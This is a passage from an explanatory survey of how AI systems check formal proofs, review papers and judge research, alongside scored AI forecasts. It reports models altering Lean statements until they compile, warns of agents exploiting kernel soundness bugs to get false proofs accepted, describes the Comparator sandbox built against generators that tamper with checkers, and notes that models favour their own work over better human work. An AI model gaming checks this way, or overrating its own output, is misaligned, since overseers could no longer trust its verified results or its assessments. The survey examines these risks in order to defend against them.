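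These audits suggest that the judges' 57.7% was slightly too low. If about 4% of the agent's 131 accepted translations were wrong, roughly 125 were faithful. Adding the 13 wrongly rejected ones gives about 138, or 61% of the 227 statements. Around a quarter of the agent's translations therefore compiled but had the wrong meaning.

Most of those errors appeared when the model could see Lean's error messages and revise its work. With this help alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted rose only from 45 to 127. The model repaired its code until Lean reported no errors, and some repairs changed the theorem. Among systems that could see the messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24.

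Such repairs also make the judges less reliable. In an experiment with the model DeepSeek V4-Pro, two automatic judges disagreed by about 7 percentage points on translations written in one attempt, but by 26 to 37 points after revision with Lean's feedback. One judge, which tested symbolically whether two formal statements were equivalent, rejected some correct translations because the model had to write them in an unusual form for Lean to accept them. A reported faithfulness rate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

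Requiring two judges to agree can add little. In the textbook study, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. *AIProver* (2026) describes an autoformalization system that varies the comparison as well as the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each compare the new Lean statement with the original text, and with an existing formal version where there is one. A translation counts as correct only if it passes every comparison with both models. This should catch more errors, but it probably also rejects more translations that are faithful.

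AI judges of translations tend to be too strict. Two members of Meek's team regraded 20 verdicts from the team's AI judge and agreed with all ten approvals but only eight of the ten rejections. Both disputed rejections resulted from a misreading of a standard Mathlib convention.

This strictness matters more as translators improve. If a judge rejects a share *f* of faithful translations and accepts a share *m* of unfaithful ones, and a share *e* of the translations are unfaithful, then the share of its rejections that point to real errors is

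$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

With *f* and *m* both at 10%, this comes to 79% when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this drop in the newest models. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by stronger models classified only four of them as translation errors. The review isn't conclusive, since Opus 5.5 took part in it and had missed about one error in six on translations that people had labeled. The team also didn't review the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. But in nine cases GPT-5.2 had graded two statements differently even though Lean proofs showed they were equivalent. The large gap between how many translations compile and how many are faithful is therefore more typical of older systems than of the newest ones, at least on textbook statements. The newest models may also have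 seen these textbooks in training.

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that the proof assistant check the answer and a person check the question. This is sensible for an important theorem with a short statement, but it would be slow for a whole textbook, and for the Hodge conjecture the question alone takes thousands of lines. AI judges can help by pointing a person to the statements most likely to be wrong, provided someone has measured the judges' errors on work of similar quality.

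### The Lean faults of 2026

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug can be enough to "prove" any statement.

People had found very few soundness bugs in Lean before 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the sudden rise that year to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs. On July 22 the Lean FRO fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

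Three days later Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to another fault in the kernel, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

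Nanoda had a different, unrelated fault. Its developers had fixed it a week before the Lean fault came to light, but an older version had accepted the false proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel and found several. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July, along with other fixes and extra safeguards. AI also found faults outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes one that the security company Trail of Bits discovered while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault, which the developers have since patched, made Lean appear to accept an absurdly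 short proof of Fermat's theorem.

The kernel faults mattered mainly for proofs built to deceive, so they give little reason to doubt older proofs written by people. The greater worry is that an AI system will exploit a fault when that is easier than proving a theorem. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". Breitner had not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being told to. But generators do learn to exploit the errors of reward models, and they would be rewarded in the same way for a false proof that a faulty kernel accepted.

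### Comparator and independent kernels

In June 2026, before these faults became known, the Lean FRO launched Comparator, a tool for checking proofs from sources that may be dishonest. A person writes a challenge, a Lean file that states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, which the generator then supplies. Comparator runs the submission in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, then exports the proof and checks it separately.

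This protects against a generator that interferes with the checking program or proves an easier theorem than the one in the challenge. It doesn't help if the challenge misstates the theorem or if the kernel that checks the exported proof is faulty. Only two of the five definite soundness bugs in the August notes affected Comparator, and those did so unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

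Running several kernels should help because a false proof has to pass all of them, but they must be up to date and independent of one another. The checker lean4lean also had the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof because its developer had copied that part of the official design. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), which describes the July 28 fix, advises anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

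Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. They need a stored record of the whole proof, which takes a lot of memory. Some older proof assistants don't have to keep the proof, because they let only the kernel create theorems. Paulson cites de Moura's March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?* for the opposing view, that a stored proof is a certificate that others can check. He compares the stored proof to a spare car towed on a trailer that breaks down along with the first, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

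Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes that Selsam found. This is good evidence against the claim that a second checker adds nothing, although those mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a proof that somebody had believed. Memory use is a fair objection, particularly for proofs with millions of lines, but a second check is probably worth the extra memory when the work comes from an untrusted AI system.

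### A kernel with its own proof

Extra kernels make an undetected fault less likely, but a verified kernel comes with a proof that its checking method is sound. Lean began shipping with one in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote the new kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. The new kernel checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

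The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through, but only if Claude's proof triggered that fault. The more practical weakness is that the proof covers con-leche's source code, while a computer runs the compiled version, so a bug in Lean's compiler could still produce a wrong verdict.

Breitner reduced this risk by using AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proving that the translation follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so checking a proof with both versions gives strong protection. One command now runs a proof through the official kernel and four others.

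When Alpöge published the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people who wanted to check it turned to con-leche, the verified kernel that Breitner had just created. Longer proofs will be harder to check. One repository already exceeds 50 million lines, and some proposed libraries would have more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside kernels won't work at that size. The Lean FRO is developing a more compact format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

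### What was left for the Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026 OpenAI presented a Lean proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and proving that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions is part of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five experts chaired by David Gross, a physicist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics.

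The committee spent much of November on checks that the kernel couldn't perform. In their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they were comparing the Lean definitions and theorem with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They also checked that the formal proof matched the informal account.

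By their fourth statement, on November 25, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, the submission passed them, and the experts accepted the result. OpenAI's proof had been valid from the start, but it took specialists to notice that the theorem fell short of the announcement and to work out what a sufficient theorem would be. Anyone relying on the computer check alone would have accepted the weaker theorem as the full result.

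The committee also criticized OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier work the construction relies on. A kernel can't detect this, because missing credit doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Finding the omission takes knowledge of the literature. An AI system could help search for earlier versions of an argument, but judging how much a new proof draws on an old one depends partly on scholarly convention.

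Some physicists objected that the committee had kept the proof to itself while it worked. Douglas and colleagues reply that the weak theorem and the missing credit justify a short, fixed delay, so that a result comes out with an account of what it establishes. But a delay keeps other experts from helping with the check. The committee decided it shouldn't set such a policy by itself. It released all the remaining OpenAI material on November 25, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew about.

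## 2026: AI review of scientific papers and research proposals

Most papers contain no formal proof that a kernel could check, and few get a month of attention from five specialists. Journals and conferences send them to a handful of volunteer referees, who judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is worth publishing. AI systems have become useful for checking correctness, but there is much less evidence that they can judge what is worth publishing.

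Referees have more to read every year. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) counts 45,354 submissions to three leading AI conferences in 2025 and estimates about 73,900 for 2026. Checking a dense proof line by line can take days, and referees at theoretical computer science conferences rarely check every proof in a submission.

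### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

The simplest way to review a paper with AI is to give a model the whole text and ask for errors. But a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one call, and it may reach that limit before it has examined every proof. Running it many times finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. An author who runs the model 10 times reads about 100 possible problems to find one critical error.

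The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which the team built mainly for mathematics and computer science, divides the work into four steps:

1. A segmenting agent groups pages that belong together, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap and needn't consist of consecutive pages.
2. The same agent gives each segment a computing budget, which is larger for dense or difficult material.
3. Review agents each check one segment in depth, with the full paper available for reference.
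4. A synthesis agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch references or theorems that a model has invented.

To test PAT, the team used SPOT, a benchmark of papers whose errors had led to a correction or retraction. They kept the 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that had errors in equations or proofs, 29 errors in all:

| Method | Errors found |
|---|---|
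| Best result in the original SPOT study (2025) | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 55.2% |
| PAT, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% |

In a math paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim. PAT constructed a counterexample to the claim, which showed that the main theorem didn't hold.

The first row of the table isn't comparable with the other two. The SPOT researchers' automatic grader required a report to match the keywords of the known error. The PAT team's grader accepted any logically equivalent description, and a member of the team audited each of its decisions. Some of the rise from 21.1% to 55.2% therefore comes from more lenient grading, and nobody has measured how much. No whole number of errors out of 29 gives 21.1%, so that figure is probably an average over several runs or comes from a different set of papers.

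The increase from 55.2% to 89.7%, or from 16 errors found to 26, is better evidence because the model and the grader stayed the same. With so few errors, PAT's true rate on similar papers could plausibly be between about 74% and 96%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of PAT's design from that of the extra computing it used. Gemini's training data may include some of the retractions, since the errors were already public.

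A bigger omission is that the test has no false-alarm rate. Jayaram and colleagues argue that if the preprint server arXiv had run a single model call on every submission, it would have caught more than half of these errors in advance, but that is true only if each paper's authors could have picked out the real error from everything else the model reported. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of what precision is possible with a different system, an AI checker for published AI papers. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes the checker reported and confirmed 83.2%. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed, so neither study alone shows how good its AI reviewer is.

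### Trials at conferences

In November 2025 Google offered PAT to researchers preparing submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and in January 2026 to those submitting to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Only the authors saw the reports, which arrived days or weeks before the deadline. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and Google surveyed the authors afterwards:

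| Response | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

More than 90% of respondents found the tool helpful, although over a third did not consider its feedback even mostly grounded. Both can be true because authors know their own papers and can dismiss most false alarms quickly, while finding one real error can justify hours of reading. One STOC team rewrote seven or eight pages after PAT found what they called "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". A referee would lose more time to the same false alarms, because somebody who didn't write the proof may need an hour to see that an objection to it is wrong.

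The share of authors with serious theory errors is harder to interpret. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers had more of these errors because machine-learning papers are often less rigorous. But the 857 replies cover at most about 18% of the reviewed submissions, and authors were probably more likely to reply if PAT had caught a serious error in their paper. The pilots also ran on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the STOC version looked only for mathematical errors, so the 89.7% on the SPOT errors doesn't apply to the tool these authors used.

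AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made AI part of its official review by giving every main-track submission one review clearly labeled as AI-generated. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared how researchers had tested such systems. According to the paper, the AAAI-26 team used inserted errors and human evaluation but didn't measure false alarms on clean papers.

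Labeling AI reviews lets editors know which objections to check, but some AI reviews arrive unlabeled. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference in full, against the conference's rules. The estimate comes from Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. Such estimates are uncertain, but even half that share would mean that many authors answered objections no person had thought through.

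### Errors inserted on purpose

Two studies from November 2026 tested AI reviewers by adding flaws to real papers, much as OpenAI had planted bugs to train CriticGPT. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. Litvak therefore also began deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

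The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. A careful referee would ask about this, because without the statement a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

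Pooling the systems' comments finds more errors but gives people much more to read. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks wrote 3,641 in total, including duplicates, so the 22 additional errors came with up to 3,129 additional comments. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and some of the other comments were surely correct, since the original papers had faults of their own. Even GPT-5.5's 51 comments per paper would take more than four hours to check at five minutes each.

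Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught 57 errors and cost about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents. Refine.ink still found the most errors that no other system caught. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add its assessments to their journals' submission process.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms. They had AI agents insert 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were of four kinds: mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Reviewers saw one clean copy of each paper and three damaged copies with at most four errors each.

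The team tested twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical. It has separate modules that read the cited papers, check equations with algebra software and recalculate numbers in code. Some of the other reviewers ran with two prompts, a single sentence asking for a referee report and a version of Skepthical's instructions that is 978 lines long. The table shows the share of inserted errors that a selection of the reviewers found:

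| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| OpenReviewer-8B (small model trained on human reviews) | 1.1% | 1.7% |

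The prompt mattered so much for Claude Code because it changed what the agent did. On the astrophysics papers, the agent wrote and ran 21 substantial scripts to check calculations with the long prompt, but none with the short prompt, although it had the same tools. Even with the long prompt, it never fetched a cited paper, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 46.7% for Skepthical, which has to fetch cited papers. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew the literature.

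Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the SPOT errors in one call. It found only 2.4% of the mathematical errors inserted into the astrophysics papers when given the short prompt, and 45.2% when given the long one. A recall figure for a paper reviewer therefore means little unless the reader knows the prompt and the kind of error.

On the clean copies, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%. This rate is the share of a reviewer's objections that are clearly false, so it is close to one minus the precision. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to mathematics were false much more often. Across the leading systems, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

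The low overall rates may make the reviewers look better than they are, because they leave out ambiguous objections and AI models made most of the judgments. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide whether mathematical objections were valid, and that module is likely to agree with Skepthical. Authors who used PAT judged its feedback less favorably. PAT is a different tool, but an author may also see immediately why a plausible objection is wrong when an AI judge doesn't.

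Neither study gave the damaged papers to human referees, so readers can use the results to rank AI reviewers but not to tell whether any finds more errors than a typical referee.

### Errors that authors later corrected

Inserted errors may be easier to find or more unusual than the ones researchers make, so other tests use errors that authors fixed in later versions of their preprints. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers with such errors. Even with eight runs per paper, two AI verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and they also reported several errors per paper that matched no known one.

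*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, introduces a larger test called MathErrataBench. The test contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, not counting typos. About a third of the issues are overclaims, such as a theorem stating that the error is proportional to the fourth power of the step size when the formula gives only the third.

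OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1%. GPT-6 Astra also found 45 of the 47 serious issues. An issue counted as serious if fixing it would require an essentially new proof or a major loss to the result, or if it could not be fixed at all.

But the scoring doesn't penalize extra reports, and GPT-6 Astra made about 15 per paper, while the other models made 2 to 7. The average paper has 3.6 known issues, of which GPT-6 Astra found 2.8, so about 12 of its 15 reports matched nothing on the list of known issues. Some of these must be real issues, because the list consists mostly of what authors happened to correct. Nobody has checked how many are real, and OSVerify's reviews of OpenAI's preprints also lack a count of false alarms. Some of the other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran at a lower reasoning setting than GPT-6 Astra.

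The test also shows that models are still far from replacing a referee who has to be thorough. GPT-6 Astra found every known issue in 46% of the papers, but it also got the severity and type of every issue right in only 12%. Models had particular trouble with overclaims in the surrounding text, such as a remark that a method converges faster than the analysis proves. On average they found 35% of these, compared with 53% of broken proof steps. To catch an overclaim, a reviewer has to compare the paper's claims with its proofs, and each may look fine by itself.

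### Judging which research is worth doing

A referee can determine whether a proof step is valid, but an error-free paper may still be too minor to publish. A list of errors can't test how well an evaluator judges merit, so researchers compare its preferences with those of experts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) collected expert scores for AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

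Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after a discussion, agreement was 68%. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's preference 77% of the time.

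The 77% is approximate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. The team instead took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose judgment set the label, then checked which score was higher. For the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure is 83%.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. This may be partly luck, because if all 19 models had guessed at random, there would have been about an even chance that the best of them got at least 55 of the 92 pairs right (60%). But Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and improved as it reasoned longer, which suggests some real ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

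Some of the models' failures may come from misunderstanding the task. The models received the same instructions as people, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but they still gave the question a lot of weight. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, a bias that Zheng and colleagues had found in the first model judges.

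A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. The models couldn't search the web. With more time, people might agree more often and models might do better, so the gap between 60% and 77% could widen or shrink.

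A deeper limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals. The benchmark rewards agreement with current researchers, who may share mistaken ideas about what will work. A model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them. A high score therefore wouldn't prove good judgment, though the models' low scores don't imply superior judgment either. Models do much better when they can test their ideas as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model outdid human experts on a benchmark of designing experiments and learning from the results.

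Self-preference is also a problem when models judge finished work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is stronger evidence of bias than the raw win rates from 2023 because people had judged the human work to be better, though Epoch's staff may have favored the style they are used to. Still, a model with this bias would be a poor judge of whether its own draft or a colleague's should go forward, and it may stop revising too early because it overrates its first attempt.

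## Forecasts that have come due and how they fared

Many people have forecast when AI would write programs and prove theorems, but hardly anyone has forecast when it would be able to check programs or proofs. We therefore have no long record for judging whether AI checkers arrived early or late. Forecasts about related abilities are still worth scoring, because they show how far off experts have been and in which direction.

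To score a forecast, you need its exact wording, the dates it was made and fell due, a criterion for whether it came true, the outcome, and the error in years. The verdict can depend on the criterion. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Headcount can show whether hospitals replaced radiologists, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than they do. Forecasts about evaluators have the same problem, because an evaluator can become reliable years before anyone accepts its decisions.

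Long-range forecasts also look worse now, as a group, than they may eventually prove to be. In 2026 we can score a forecast for 2050 only if the event has already happened, which means the predicted date was too late. We cannot yet score the forecasts for 2050 that will turn out to be right or too early.

### Producing work and evaluating it

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the first survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). In a later one, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Neither survey's tasks included reviewing someone's code or checking a proof.

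Two tasks in the later survey come close to checking code or research. One was to find and patch a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users, after a one-sentence request. The researchers' combined answers gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by about 2033. AI could probably do it by 2026, when AI reviewers were finding serious bugs in established open-source software and coding agents were routinely fixing what the reviewers reported. The other task was to replicate a published machine-learning study, which is a way of checking it. The combined answers gave AI an even chance of doing that by 2035.

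Forecasts about AI that produces work bear indirectly on AI that checks it. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written after AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, explains that a system can't surpass people by studying a fixed set of human solutions. Its developers therefore need a way to verify solutions that people couldn't have produced. If systems that produce work improve faster than expected, their developers have probably found good checks to train them with. The essay treated a temporary slowdown in mathematics for lack of such checks as possible but not likely, and none came.

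But the check used in training may be a Lean kernel or a program that compares final answers, and neither can review an informal proof. A model that generates good answers isn't necessarily good at evaluating them, as Claude Opus 4.8's results on undergraduate proofs showed.

Some famous results also need very little checking. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns when you can work backward from the outputs of a certain kind of function to its inputs. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how AI refuted it in July 2026 with a function that meets the conjecture's condition everywhere but sends three different inputs to the same output. The function was hard to find, but anyone with algebra software can confirm that it works. The result is therefore a major success for a generator but provides almost no evidence about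 evaluators.

### The scores

In the tables, "too late" means that the event came before the forecast date. Survey dates are those by which researchers' combined answers gave an even chance, and errors are differences between calendar years. The first table covers producing work:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python (survey) | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late |
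| Match the best Putnam contestants (survey) | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Match the best Putnam contestants (survey) | 2022 | 2027 | 2025 | 2 years too late |
| Solve a long-standing open problem (survey) | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
| Solve a long-standing open problem (survey) | 2024 | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals (survey) | 2016 | 2059 | Undecided | Undecided |
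| IMO gold medal (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 2021–22 | 2025 | 2025 | Met |
| IMO gold medal ($500 bet) | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | Met |
| Write better proofs than the median mathematician (Chenyang An) | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | 2026 | Met |
| Millennium Prize problem solved by an OpenAI o-series model (Aidan McLau) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, by a later model | 1 year too early |
| Prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as the programmer Victor Taelin (Taelin) | 2024 | 2025 | Missed | Too early |
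| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed | Too early |

The second covers evaluating it:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and patch a security flaw (survey) | 2023 | 2033 or sooner | Probably met by 2026 | Up to 7 years too late |
| Replicate a machine-learning study (survey) | 2023 | 2035 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Successful autoformalization (Christian Szegedy) | 2020 | No date | Partly met | Can't be scored |
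| Check informal proofs better than the median mathematician (Chenyang An) | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Not shown by early December | Undecided |

### What AI researchers expected

The surveys' biggest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam. Nine years later, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score on the 2024 exam. Only 45 people answered that question, but a larger sample wouldn't have helped much if most AI researchers shared their view.

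The item about solving a long-standing problem gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations met it in September 2026. OpenAI's system then solved hundreds of smaller open problems in October, which leaves little doubt that it has this ability.

It is less clear whether AI can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, because the survey's wording includes "generating the theorems to prove." OpenAI's system mostly answered questions that mathematicians had already asked. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they came up with were either boring or obviously true or false. If we ignore the requirement to generate the theorems, the 2016 forecast put this milestone 33 years too late.

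The first survey's forecasts looked very good for a while. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared them with what had happened by about 2023 and found that six milestones came earlier than expected and six came later. (Alexander dates some of the 2016 answers several years differently from the published figures, but this matters little when some errors are 25 years.) In the 2022 survey, though, all nine milestones that had happened by then came earlier than the researchers predicted. Some had happened before the survey. Researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but it had already done so in 2021. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within three months, when researchers had predicted they would take four to ten years.

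Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something moderately hard, whatever the state of the technology. If so, they would give about the same number in any year, and the predicted date would move a year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted date moved three years later, halfway between the six years this pattern would produce and no change.

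The question about long-standing problems also fits this explanation. In late 2023, researchers estimated that one would be solved in 27 years. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on a survey a year later, gives an estimate of about 29 years. The surveys may have combined the answers in slightly different ways, so the small increase means little. But AI had improved a good deal in the meantime, so the estimate should have fallen substantially.

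Public forecasting sites do better than guessing, though their advantage seems smaller on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on questions in general but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

In 2021 Metaculus asked its forecasters when AI would get more than 80% of contest-level programming problems right on the first try. In March 2025 the median answer was 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2025 to 2029. It isn't 2027 yet, so it's too soon to know whether the median was too early. By the end of 2025, AI had solved 53% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, another test of contest programming, but the two sets of problems may differ a lot in difficulty.

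### Bets on an olympiad gold medal

Some forecasters staked money or reputation on when AI would win gold at the IMO. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took the side that it would happen by 2025 in a bet with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who had proposed debate between AI systems. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal cutoff. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet from 2023, and that prediction came true a year early. One commenter had put the chance at 30% to 35%, on the stricter condition that the system had not trained on earlier contest problems.

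The bettor also wrote in advance that losing would mean that good search methods are harder to find for mathematics than for games such as Go, and that superintelligence is further away. Few forecasters do this, and it makes a forecast much more informative, because a bettor who loses can't easily explain the result away.

People in that discussion were partly wrong about how AI would get there. One commenter called mathematics "easy" for AI because a proof assistant can check any number of practice proofs. But *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2025 results came from systems that reasoned in ordinary language. Without a proof assistant, developers need another source of feedback, and DeepSeek's published method uses a trained verifier. The olympiad forecasts are therefore better evidence about evaluators than the forecasts about open problems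 are, at least for proofs of contest length.

The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) checked shorter-term forecasts it had made in January. It had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, but only a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In July, several systems got a perfect score at the olympiad. By August, AI had also settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but readers doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The blog judged the paper milestone beaten "in spirit" and thought that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected overall, with mathematics furthest ahead. The blog had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which probably also makes them easier for AI.

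### Daniel Litt's bet

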